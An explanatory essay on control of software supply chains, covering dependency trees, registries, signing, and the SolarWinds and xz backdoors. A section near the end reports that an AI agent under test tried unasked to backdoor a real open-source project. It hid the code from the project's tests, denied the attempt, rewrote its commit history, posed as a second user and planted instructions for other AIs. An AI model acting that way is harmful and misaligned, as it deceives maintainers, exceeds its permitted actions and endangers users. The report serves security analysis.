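# Control of software supply chains as a source of power when AI writes most code

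## How does software reach the machines that run it?

A software supply chain is the people, code, tools and services that a program passes through before it runs on a user's machine. The chain was short for much of the history of computing. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025), organizations wrote their software in isolation and did not widely adopt reusable components until the 1990s, when they mostly reused their own. Public code-sharing sites such as SourceForge and later GitHub made it easy to build on strangers' code, and central download services then automated the fetching. Kalu and Davis cite a Synopsys measurement that open-source components, meaning code that anyone may read, copy and reuse, make up about 80% of a typical codebase.

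A company that sells a program has usually written only a small part of it. The rest comes from people its staff have never met, through services that other companies run, and any of these people or companies could change the program along the way. We can see who they are by following one program. Suppose a bicycle repair shop hires a developer to make a web page where customers can book repairs.

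### From the editor to the registry

Software starts as source code, the human-readable text of a program. A developer can type it herself, ask an AI code-writing model to generate it from instructions, or give the job to a coding agent, which is a code-writing model that also runs commands, installs packages and edits the project by itself. The code then goes to a hosting service such as GitHub, which keeps every version and lets a second person review each change.

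The shop already has to trust the author, the reviewer and the hosting company. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply chain security, cites the case of the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the code pushed a change that redirected money to the contractor. A reviewer can approve such a change without reading it. Staff at the hosting company can do even more. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an employee who sends a doctored copy of the source to one customer's build machine and the ordinary copy to everyone else.

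A developer building a booking page uses existing packages for the calendar, web requests and email. A package is a unit of reusable code with a name and a version number, and a package that a program needs in order to build or run is a dependency. In JavaScript, the usual language of web pages, the developer lists her dependencies in a configuration file, with the versions she will accept. The entry "7.5.4" pins a dependency to that exact version. The entry "^8.3.5" lets it float, so the installer takes the newest version from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0. Floating relies on the convention that package developers raise the first number only when a change may break other people's programs, the second for new features and the third for fixes.

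A floating dependency picks up both security fixes and sabotage as soon as they are released, while a pinned one picks up neither until the developer updates it by hand. Pinning applies only to the packages the developer names, not to the packages those depend on. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for a large sample of JavaScript projects. In projects with 498 or more packages, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories studied, pinning the named packages did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could even increase it, because of how the installer resolves versions. A lock file fixes the exact version of every package in a project, but only for the finished application, because a package's author cannot pass a lock file on to the package's users.

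The installer fetches the packages from a registry, a service where people publish and download them, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) counted 3,946,361 packages and about 36 million versions on npm in September 2023. Anyone with an account can publish a new package and become its maintainer, a person with the right to change a project or publish new versions of its package, and can then appoint other maintainers. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reported that nobody systematically vetted new code on npm and that nothing tied published files to public source code, so a maintainer could show one thing on GitHub and publish another. A JavaScript package also has all the privileges of the program that loads it, so on a server a package that colors text can read files and open network connections.

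A developer trusts every maintainer not to publish something harmful, and the registry's operator not to swap a file, withhold it or misuse the record of who downloaded it.

### How ten packages become hundreds

The packages that the developer names are her direct dependencies. Those packages have dependencies too, which have dependencies in turn, and all of these are indirect dependencies of the booking page. A made-up tree, much smaller than a real one:

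```
booking-page
├── web-framework
│   ├── router
│   │   └── path-parser
│   ├── template-engine
│   │   ├── html-escaper
│   │   └── path-parser
│   └── logger
│       └── color-codes
└── date-picker
    ├── date-math
    └── color-codes
```

The developer named two packages and got nine (path-parser and color-codes each appear twice). Whoever maintains color-codes can change how both the web framework and the date picker behave, and the developer may never have heard of color-codes.

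Real dependency trees are far wider. Hutchings, who manages GitHub's supply chain security products, has written that the median JavaScript project on GitHub names 10 packages and pulls in 683 more indirectly. That figure comes from GitHub's *The 2020 State of the Octoverse* (2020) and is now dated. *How many dependencies an npm package and project has* (2026), by the website-monitoring vendor Enterno, measured a new project built with Next.js, a popular website framework. The project named 10 or 11 packages and installed 348. There were 10 packages at the first level of the tree, 61 at the second, 118 at the third, 107 at the fourth, and smaller numbers at deeper levels, down to the ninth.

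Enterno also found that 87% of that tree is development tooling that never reaches the finished site. This reduces the risk to the shop's customers more than to the developer, because the tooling still runs on her computer and on the machine that builds the page, where passwords and keys are often stored.

JavaScript has the worst reputation for pulling in indirect dependencies, perhaps unfairly. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) took 50 popular projects from each of ten package systems and divided each project's indirect dependencies by its direct ones. The ratio averaged 24.7 for Java, 4.3 for JavaScript's npm and just under 1 for Rust. Java projects declared only 5.4 packages on average, but those were big frameworks that brought in 75 more.

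The people who can change packages matter more than the packages themselves. Using data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Enterno's literature review found no later count of the maintainers.

### Building, signing and updating

Next the developer has to turn her source code and all those packages into files that a server and a browser can run. A build service such as GitHub Actions does this automatically by starting a machine, fetching everything and running the toolchain, which is the set of compilers, runtimes, package managers and checkers that developers use to write and build software. Tampering at this step is hard to spot because the source code stays clean, and it is how attackers got into the products of the software company SolarWinds. SLSA gives an example with tar, a common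 tool for packing files. An attacker who controls the copy of tar on the build machine can put a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone access the user did not grant, into every program that tar packs. In another example, an attacker leaves a part in the build cache, where the service keeps finished parts to save time. The login check in that part always returns "true", and later builds use it. The shop therefore trusts the operator of the build service, its administrators, and the makers of every tool on the machine.

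The developer then signs the finished file. Her software computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key that only she should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed with that private key. A valid signature does not show that the code is harmless, and a thief who steals the key can sign too. Provenance, a signed record of which source code and which build produced a file, adds more information, but it is only as trustworthy as the build service that issues it.

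Kalu and Davis argue that signatures are necessary even when the registry is well defended, because files then pass through mirrors, company caches, content delivery networks and sometimes a removable disk carried into an offline network. A signature stays with the file through these steps, but the registry's safeguards do not.

The program then reaches the shop's server, and customers' browsers download the page's code when they visit, without asking whether they want the new version. Installed programs can also change without asking, through automatic updates. The program contacts its vendor's server, downloads a newer version, ideally checks the signature, and replaces itself. Automatic updates are used because they deliver fixes quickly, but they also let whoever controls the update channel put new code on every user's machine within hours. SecurityWeek reports that two US agencies, CISA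 (cybersecurity) and NIST (standards), list hijacking updates, tampering with code signing and compromising open-source code as common techniques in supply chain attacks.

### Four forms of leverage

Whoever controls any of these steps can cut off, alter, steer or watch the software of those who depend on that step.

Suppose the registry's operator cuts off the repair shop's country by blocking all users there. The booking page stays online because the server already has its files, but the next time the developer tries to fix a bug, the downloads fail and she cannot build a new version.

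Altering means changing what runs. The maintainer of color-codes gets tired of the work and gives the package to a helpful stranger, who releases a version with a few extra lines that copy customers' phone numbers to a server abroad. The dependency isn't pinned to a specific version, so the next build includes those lines. The xz backdoor of 2024 also arrived in a release of a trusted package.

Steering influences which software gets used, and it needs no malicious code. For example, the company behind a coding agent could set it to use the company's own payment service whenever someone asks for a checkout. Even if the service works fine, after a year thousands of small shops could be paying the company a fee, with hardly any of their owners remembering that they chose the service.

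A party can also just monitor which software others install. For example, if a build service logs every package version its customers install, a government could order the operator to hand over the log and learn which hospitals still use a version with a known security hole.

All of these are possible at many points in the chain, but most of the time they would have little effect. The effect depends first on the number of dependents. Zimmermann and colleagues define a package's reach as the set of packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and popular npm packages often had a reach of more than 100,000. Some maintainers' packages had a combined reach of hundreds of thousands.

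Reach is not enough for every form of leverage, though. In March 2016 the removal of left-pad, a tiny utility, made a large share of npm packages unavailable, but the disruption was brief because anyone can copy a few lines of open-source code. The maintainer of a small package has much more power to change it than to withdraw it, because a change spreads automatically. Cutting people off becomes serious when there are few substitutes and switching is difficult, which is far more true of a registry than of a package. A rival registry would have to copy millions of packages and persuade maintainers to publish there and toolmakers to look there, all at about the same time.

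Leverage also depends on how freely the controller can act and how visible its actions are. An administrator who needs a colleague's approval for every change has less leverage than one who can act alone, and a company that can rewrite its terms of service overnight has more leverage than one bound by a contract. Dependents cannot resist or leave over something they never notice. A doctored copy sent to a single customer is hard to catch, and steering may be harder to catch because there is no altered file to find.

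### Weaponized interdependence

The study of international politics already has a theory of cutting off and watching others through networks. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) try to explain how states coerce each other through global economic networks. They open with the US decision in May 2018 to leave the Iran nuclear agreement and reimpose sanctions, many of which hit foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. They focus on who has authority over a network's hubs, the few points through which most of its traffic passes, whereas older accounts focused on the size of a country's market or how much one country needed another's goods.

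Hubs form without anyone planning to use them as weapons. Newcomers join where others already are, each one makes the service more useful, and leaving eventually becomes difficult. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, grew from about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with power over such a hub can limit or penalize others' use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else.

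To gain either power, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders, so geography alone is not enough. Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that the United States and its allies could use both powers in financial messaging. In internet communications, the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that the network shut other states out.

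The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had thought that networks have several hubs, that dependence runs both ways, and that lopsided positions even out with time. Farrell and Newman grant that networks may change in the longer term, but think that over the short and medium term growth favors the nodes that are already well connected. The npm data seem to fit Farrell and Newman's view better, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that the influence of individual packages and maintainers had grown continuously for several years.

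The theory only partly fits software. It fits best where a hub is a company that a government can give orders to. It explains less about a lone maintainer, who takes orders from nobody and can still do damage on several continents. A registry also differs from SWIFT in that the recipient's computer runs what it receives instead of just reading it. Altering and steering have no real counterpart in the chokepoint or the panopticon.

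Those are the forms of leverage that code-writing models affect most directly. When the developer wrote the booking page herself, she chose the calendar package and the wording of each line, and thousands of other developers chose differently. A coding agent makes these choices for many developers at once, and its supplier enters the chain at the first step, before any reviewer has seen the code. But the agent still downloads packages from the same registries, and the code still goes through the same build services.

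## What did SolarWinds and the xz backdoor show?

The SolarWinds and xz attacks left enough of a record to follow almost from start to finish. Both altered widely trusted software in the middle of the supply chain, past the point where a reviewer would normally look. They had little else in common. The SolarWinds attack began with a break-in at the company, while the xz attack began with a polite volunteer who offered to help an overworked programmer.

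### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government ran it. Software like this is a good place for attackers to hide because it must be able to reach most of the machines it monitors. Some customers had also given it access to their Microsoft email accounts.

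Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, reported SolarWinds' finding that intruders first got into its development environment on September 4, 2019. Nobody has publicly established how they got in, though they may have used a hijacked company email account. In October they added a trial change with no backdoor to an Orion build, evidently to test whether it would appear in the finished software. Over the winter they set up the servers they would later use to send commands, and updates containing the backdoor began to go out in March 2020.

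CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* the tool that the attackers ran on SolarWinds' build server. Sunspot started whenever the server did, under a name that looked like an ordinary Windows component. Every second it checked whether MsBuild, Microsoft's tool for compiling programs, was running. If so, it read the instructions MsBuild had received to see whether the job was Orion. When it was, Sunspot replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor, which investigators named Sunburst. It put the original file back after MsBuild finished, so a developer who opened the file before or after the build saw the code her team had written.

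Most of Sunspot's safeguards were there to avoid breaking builds, since a failed build would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause. Before each swap, it checked the source file's hash to make sure the file was the version the attackers expected. It turned off compiler warnings around the injected lines. The attackers could also stop it without interrupting a swap in progress, which could have left a half-altered file behind.

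SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own key, as it did every release, so the attackers didn't need to steal the key or forge a signature. The signature didn't protect customers because the attackers had tampered with the update before SolarWinds signed it.

The company first told investors that up to 18,000 customers may have installed the poisoned versions, according to *Judge Dismisses Most Of SEC’s Suit Against An IT Management Software Company*, a summary of the later court case by the law firm A&O Shearman. After infecting a machine, Sunburst lay dormant for about two weeks and then contacted the attackers' servers, with traffic that imitated SolarWinds' own. SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred customers seemed to interest the attackers and received further tools, which is roughly 2% of those exposed. The US Treasury and part of the Commerce Department were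 the first victims to become public. In some networks the attackers also forged login credentials, which let them keep their access even after Orion was removed.

That 2% reflects the attackers' apparent goal of secretly reading the mail of a few governments and companies. It is a poor measure of what they could have done. A group that wanted to wreck machines might have used most of the 18,000 footholds on the same day.

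FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the attack when it investigated the theft of its own hacking tools and traced the break-in to an Orion update. According to Baker Botts, another law firm that followed the case, SolarWinds received the warning on December 12, 2020, about nine months after the first poisoned updates. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that SolarWinds acknowledged two customers had contacted its support staff earlier about problems that, in hindsight, appear to have been part of the attack.

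CrowdStrike declined at first to tie the tools to any known group. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denied responsibility.

No court ever decided how bad SolarWinds' security had been, or whether better security would have kept the intruders out. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief security officer, Timothy Brown, over their statements about the company's security. The judge dismissed most of the case, criticizing the claims about the company's first notice of the attack as speculation from hindsight, but let a claim about a security statement on its website go forward. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), a release of November 20, 2025, announced that the agency was dropping the rest of the case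 for good "in the exercise of its discretion".

### The xz backdoor, 2021–2024

xz is a format for compressing files, and the programs that handle it are called XZ Utils. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed the format with others between 2005 and 2008. It makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip does, and over the years it spread to nearly every Linux distribution (a ready-made version of the Linux operating system, such as Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu). By 2021 Collin was looking after XZ Utils more or less alone, without pay.

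The best account of what happened next is *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), which reconstructs events day by day from public emails and code changes. On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. The patches that followed also look fine, even in retrospect.

In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version still had a maintainer. Collin apologized for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and added that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about his mental health, then asked why he did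 not hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. The journalist Brian Krebs pointed out that their email addresses never turned up anywhere else, even in leaked databases. This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Cox thinks they were probably there to push Collin into giving up control, and it's hard to come up with a better explanation.

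Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Over the following year the account made a series of small changes that make sense only when put together:

- It redirected the alerts from Google's automated bug-hunting service to itself.
- It merged a speed improvement, contributed by a "Hans Jansen" with no other trace on the internet, that later gave the backdoor its way in.
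- It switched off the feature behind that improvement in Google's tests.
- It moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan could control.

Each of these had a plausible technical reason, and Cox acknowledges that some may have been innocent. A reviewer looking at any one of them alone would have found little to object to.

The backdoor came in two parts. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added compressed test files to the public repository with malicious code hidden inside them, though the files did nothing on their own. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to test against, and the project had documented for years that many of its test files had no readable source.

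A few lines in a build script activated them. These lines were only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source code that a maintainer prepares for each version and that distributions download, and never in the public repository. Archives normally contain some generated scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one did not look strange. Collin's page on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

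The script also checked where it was running, and acted only during a Debian or Red Hat style package build on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine, so someone who downloaded the archive and compiled it by hand got a clean library.

The xz backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely to most of the world's servers. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises everything else on the machine. The modified version loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded the xz library. The backdoor therefore got into the login program through a dependency of a dependency, and replaced a function that checks login keys. Arch Linux and Gentoo did not modify OpenSSH this way, so the attack could not affect their login servers.

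The xz backdoor was also built for one user, responding only to commands signed with a private key that the attacker held. To everyone else, an infected server behaved normally, so a rival could not use the backdoor and a researcher could not find infected servers by trying it on them. The key holder could run any command without logging in. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, nobody has seen the backdoor in use, so we don't know what commands the attacker would have run.

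Then the attacker had to get the new version into the distributions quickly. On February 29 an unconnected developer proposed that systemd stop loading the xz library, as part of a general effort to slim it down, and the project accepted the change on March 5. This change would have closed the route into OpenSSH in future versions of systemd. Meanwhile, a memory-checking tool was reporting errors on Red Hat systems, and on March 9 Jia Tan published version 5.6.1, with a cover story, to stop the errors. Jia Tan lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the update, and Hans Jansen reappeared to lobby Debian.

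Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using far more computing power than they should. His post to a public security mailing list on March 29, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reports that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 without it. Freund writes that he is not a security researcher. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then found that the problem was in xz itself. The delay came from the backdoor searching the login program's memory for functions to replace.

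The distributions went back to older versions almost at once. Debian rebuilt its build machines in case the infection had spread to them, and Ubuntu delayed a test release by a week. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account and, for a few days, Collin's too. Collin published a clean version on May 29, 2024. The lessons-learned article he promised on the project's page has taken much longer than he expected.

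### The two side by side

| | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Who held control of the step | A company, and from September 2019 also the intruders inside it | One unpaid maintainer, joined in 2022 by "Jia Tan" |
| How the attacker gained control | Break-in, exact route unsettled | Two years of useful work, plus pressure from accounts that were probably fake |
| Where the change was | In one source file, only while the compiler was running | Inert test files in public, the trigger only in the release archive |
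| Safeguard satisfied but useless | SolarWinds' genuine signature on the update | Jia Tan's genuine signature on the archive, and a public repository that anyone could read |
| Machines exposed | Up to 18,000 customers, of whom a few hundred received further tools | Mostly test versions of Debian, Fedora and others; nobody has a count |
| Time from release to discovery | About nine months | Five weeks |
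| How it came to light | FireEye, a customer, was investigating a break-in at its own offices | Freund chased a half-second delay |

Signatures failed in the SolarWinds attack because the company, an honest signer, did not have sole control of its machine. In the xz case, the signer, Jia Tan, had full control of the machine but was the attacker.

The remedies would differ too. If SolarWinds' builds gave identical files each time, the company could have detected the tampering by compiling the same source again on an untouched machine and comparing the results. Rebuilding from the xz archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so someone would have had to compare the archive with the public repository to find it.

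The exposure figures are hard to compare. SolarWinds had a customer list, so it could set an upper limit on the damage within days, but nobody has a list of who installed xz. The computer scientist Alex Stamos said that an undetected backdoor would have been a master key to hundreds of millions of machines. His figure assumes that the poisoned versions would have reached the stable releases that companies run. The systemd change would eventually have reduced the number of vulnerable machines, though a stable release that shipped before that change might have stayed vulnerable for years.

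### Did open source fail?

People often conclude from xz that open source failed, and they are partly right. A large part of the internet depended on software that, in practice, one tired person maintained, and the attacker gained control of it by being friendly to him while others were hostile. The public repository may have given people false comfort, since the code that mattered was in the release archive. Distributions downloaded that archive without checking it against the repository, although both were public.

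But "open source" is too broad a category. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the affair, points out that large companies pay the engineers who write most of the Linux kernel, while many small components that everything also depends on get very little money. A manipulation like the one Collin faced would be much harder in a project with a dozen paid maintainers who know each other. So the weakness was that a program could become critical without anyone telling or paying the person in charge of it. Companies also have neglected critical programs, but an outsider usually can't start working on them by sending in patches.

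The opposite conclusion is that open source worked, because Freund, a stranger to the project, found the xz backdoor before it got into many production systems. This is also partly right. Freund could take the library apart, compare it with the source, read the project's history and post his evidence for anyone to check, and other people joined the analysis within hours. FireEye had to work out what was in Orion from compiled files. The xz backdoor went undetected for five weeks and the Orion backdoor for nine months, which seems to favor open source.

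The openness of the code explains why the investigation was quick once it began, but it does much less to explain why it began. Freund found the backdoor because he noticed that something was slow, not because he was reviewing xz, and the attacker's inefficient search had caused the slowdown. With a faster search and no memory errors, version 5.6.1 might well have gone into the spring releases of several distributions. Openness also does not deserve credit for the systemd change, which had nothing to do with security.

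A third view is that buyers are safer with a commercial vendor, and vendors do have advantages. SolarWinds could hire outside investigators, notify its customers and issue new versions, and it risked losses in court. Collin had to restore xz while his own account was suspended and he had too many emails to answer. Vendors also don't normally give a stranger publishing rights just for being helpful on a mailing list.

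SolarWinds customers had no way to inspect what they were buying, and the company missed two hints that came through its support desk. In November 2019, when the intruders were already inside, a security researcher also warned SolarWinds that anyone could upload files to one of its download servers. Nobody has shown that the intruders used that hole. They relied on customers' trust in the vendor to get the update installed.

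Arghire (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign*, reported in October that attackers had also tampered several times with AOMEI Backupper, a commercial backup program. For short periods, users received a program that fetched a backdoor. Keeping these periods short gives customers and security companies less time to spot the bad copy. It is hard to tell from single cases whether vendors are attacked more or less often than open-source projects, but paying for software clearly does not rule out this kind of attack.

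### How many others were there?

These two cases don't show how common such attacks are, because we know about them only through discoveries that each involved a good deal of luck. If defenders catch half of all attempts as skilled as xz, one catch suggests that roughly one other got through. If they catch one in ten, it suggests roughly nine others did. The record doesn't show which rate is closer, and attackers who know of undiscovered attacks have no reason to disclose them.

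There are a few hints that the number isn't zero. Schneier on Security recounts that in 2021 the account later tied to Jia Tan changed another open-source project, libarchive, replacing a function with one that programmers had long regarded as less safe. No one noticed at the time, and people re-examined the change only because of xz. It is unclear whether it was malicious. Two weeks after Freund's post, two foundations that support open-source projects warned that strangers had approached JavaScript projects in a similar way, friendly but very insistent about becoming maintainers. Those projects' maintainers were suspicious and refused, but a maintainer who had agreed would have had nothing to report.

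In the xz case, we also don't know whether Jia Tan was one person or a team. Some researchers thought the attacker's patience suggested a state intelligence service, and one thought the style fit the group behind SolarWinds. But style is weak evidence, and nobody has identified the operator. Mastronardi argues that nobody may ever do so. We can't tell whether the attacker was targeting all servers or only a handful. The SolarWinds attackers used their access, so we at least know what they did with it.

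### What a coding agent would change

Jia Tan's campaign took 29 months from first patch to exposure, and it required a steady supply of competent code and several fake identities that had to stay consistent. A capable coding agent can do all of this with little human effort, and in the summer of 2026 one tried to without being asked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly decided that a stranger's open-source project was connected to its exercise and set out to plant malicious code in it.

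The episode looks like a faster version of the xz attack. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt. It hid malicious code inside a working bug fix and wrote that code so it would not run in the project's automated tests. When somebody objected in public, the agent denied everything, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account, posing as an ordinary user, to say that the code was fine.

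The maintainer refused the change anyway. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had raised the alarm, so the defense again depended on an outsider who happened to look.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' safeguards against hacking, and some of the task instructions were faulty. The institute also can't say how far the agent believed it was still in a test. The agent failed, and its 34 hours can't fairly be compared with Jia Tan's 29 months. It skipped the slow part of Jia Tan's method, which was to do useful work until someone granted maintainer access. But there's no obvious reason an agent couldn't do that part too, on two hundred projects at once, with a different set of personas for each.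 Maintainers have long treated a record of good patches as evidence of good faith, mostly because good patches took effort, so that record is weaker evidence now that agents can write good patches easily.

False identities would have mattered much less at SolarWinds, where the attackers never asked anyone to accept their code. Agents might instead have changed the work after the update went out. Going through a victim's network by hand takes skilled people. Secrecy was probably the main reason the attackers stopped at a few hundred victims, but a shortage of staff may have been another. If so, cheap agents would raise the 2%. This is a guess, but defenders should probably not count on attackers being short of staff.

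AI also reduces the human effort that review takes, and for xz that could have made a large difference. An agent could have compared every release archive with its repository and read every line that differed, which is too dull for most volunteers. It might have flagged the new test files, which Freund later noticed were not used in any test. It might have caught a typing error that Jia Tan planted in February 2024, which quietly disabled a security feature and which Collin seems to have missed. It could also have dealt with some of the patches that were piling up in 2022, which would have given Kumar and Ens less to complain about.

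There is some evidence that models can do this sort of reading at scale. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Mythos over more than 7,000 open-source projects, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* reports that it found crashes in about 600 of them and ten severe flaws. The article is skeptical, and points out that Anthropic's larger claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. Even the smaller figure is far more than volunteers could have managed in the same time. These flaws were accidents, though, and nobody had tried to hide them from reviewers, as someone planting a backdoor would.

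An agent reviewing SolarWinds' source code would not have caught the attack, because the code was clean. It would have had to watch the build server or pick up on other evidence, such as two customers reporting what looked like the same odd behavior to the support desk.

An agent that reviews code can also become a target. AISI recorded the Mythos 5 agent leaving instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them, and sending people files in the hope that they or their coding tools would run them. A maintainer who hands reviewing to an agent has to worry about hidden commands, which could not be used on a human reviewer like Collin, as well as the kind of pressure with which Jia Tan's accounts could wear Collin down.

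## Who governs the package registries?

During the cleanup after the xz backdoor, GitHub suspended the account of Lasse Collin, the program's legitimate maintainer, along with the attacker's. The operators of package registries have the same kind of power over everyone who publishes with them. They can take a package down, give its name to someone else or lock its author out, and people who depend on it may only find out when a build fails.

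The eight registries below serve most of the popular programming languages. Some belong to very large companies, others to charities that struggle to pay their staff.

| Registry | Operator and its legal form | Who pays | Who can remove a package | Who can transfer a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | GitHub, a company that Microsoft owns | GitHub | The author, soon after release or if almost nobody uses it; GitHub staff | The owner; GitHub staff |
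| PyPI (Python) | Python Software Foundation, a US charity with an elected board | Donors, sponsors, grants, donated hosting | The owner; PyPI administrators | The owner; administrators, for abandoned names |
| Maven Central (Java) | Sonatype, a private company | Sonatype | Sonatype | Names follow internet domains, which Sonatype checks |
| crates.io (Rust) | Rust Foundation, a nonprofit with corporate members, together with a volunteer team | Member companies, donated hosting | The owner, in narrow cases; the crates.io team | The owner; rarely the team |
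| RubyGems.org (Ruby) | Ruby Central, a US charity whose board picks its own members | Sponsors, grants, donated hosting | The owner; Ruby Central's administrators | The owner; the administrators have the technical means |
| NuGet (.NET) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft staff; an author can only hide a package | The owner; Microsoft staff |
| Packagist (PHP) | A private company of the same name | Mostly sales of a paid service for private code | The author, if few people use it; Packagist staff | The owner; Packagist staff |
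| Go module proxy | Google | Google | Google; an author cannot withdraw the stored copy | Whoever controls the web address |

Every operator except Google can also suspend a publisher's account. Go has no publisher accounts. *Dependencies should be fetched directly from VCS* (Tournoij, 2026) explains that a Go package's name is the web address of its source code, so authors never upload anything, and the proxy keeps copies in case an author deletes the original. Whoever runs the site at that address therefore has power over the name, and that site is very often GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Including Go, Microsoft has considerable influence over three of the eight registries.

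We know most about an administrator's powers at RubyGems.org, because its operator had to explain them in public. According to Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), anyone with access to the admin panel can change a package's owners, block users, withdraw packages, reset passwords and run any command on the registry's database. Ruby Central's *Ruby Shield* describes one check on these powers. By default, Ruby's dependency tool now stores a fingerprint of every package a project uses and refuses a file that does not match. If an administrator swapped an old file, many machines would reject it, but the fingerprint does not protect against changes to a version that nobody has installed yet.

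### left-pad and node-ipc

In early 2016, the messaging company Kik wanted the name of an npm package called kik, which belonged to a programmer named Azer Koçulu. He refused to give it up, so Kik went to npm, then an independent startup, and npm's managers gave the company the name under their dispute policy. On March 22, Koçulu withdrew all his packages, more than 250 of them, in protest. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the front of text until it reaches a set length. Babel, a tool that much of the JavaScript world relied on, depended on left-pad indirectly, and builds started failing within minutes.

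Another programmer published a working replacement for left-pad under the same name about ten minutes after its author withdrew it. But the replacement had a new version number, and many projects required the exact old version. About two and a half hours after the withdrawal, npm's staff restored that version from a backup against the author's wishes. They were entitled to do so because left-pad's license let anyone redistribute the code.

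Koçulu could break all those builds only because npm let authors withdraw their packages at any time. npm soon changed its rules so that authors can withdraw a package freely only in the first 72 hours after publishing it, and only if no other package on npm depends on it. npm's staff kept their powers to reassign package names and restore files. The protest's lasting effect was to shift some power from authors to the registry, which was the opposite of what Koçulu wanted but probably good for everyone who builds software.

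The new rule did not address authors who stay on the registry and change their packages. On March 7 and 8, 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the maintainer of node-ipc, Brandon Nozaki Miller, published two updates containing code that checked a computer's location and, if the computer was in Russia or Belarus, overwrote its files with heart emojis. A week later, Miller made node-ipc depend on a new package, peacenotwar, which left a protest message on users' desktops in any country. Vue.js, a popular web framework, had not pinned its version of node-ipc, so some of its users received the new code automatically. The makers of Unity Hub, a program for game developers, also shipped the protest message and issued a fix the same day.

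The package's rightful owner published the version from his own account. Registry staff can remove such a version after someone complains, but by then it has run on other people's machines.

### The RubyGems dispute

In the npm cases, everyone knew who the registry's operator was, but in September 2025 the people who ran Ruby's registry had a dispute over who its operator was.

Ruby programmers install packages, called gems, with two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, which download them from the registry, RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, which began in 2001 as a conference organizer, helped pay for the registry's hosting, while volunteers did most of the work. In 2021 Ruby Central merged with Ruby Together, a group that André Arko, the longtime lead of Bundler, had set up to pay maintainers.

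The code for the two programs and for the registry sat in one shared GitHub account, called an organization. Membership of its teams also decided who could put new code on the live registry and who could open the admin panel. Five people administered a business account above the organization, which let them add or remove anyone in it. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, was not one of the five, so he could not remove anybody without asking one of them, even though Ruby Central was legally responsible for the registry.

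Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, reports that Ruby Central had also not raised all of its $1.4 million budget for 2025. Sidekiq, a company that sells software to Ruby developers, withdrew a $250,000 pledge because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the Ruby on Rails framework, to speak at its conference. Arko resigned as an adviser over the same invitation but kept a paid role as backup on-call engineer, at about $50,000 a year.

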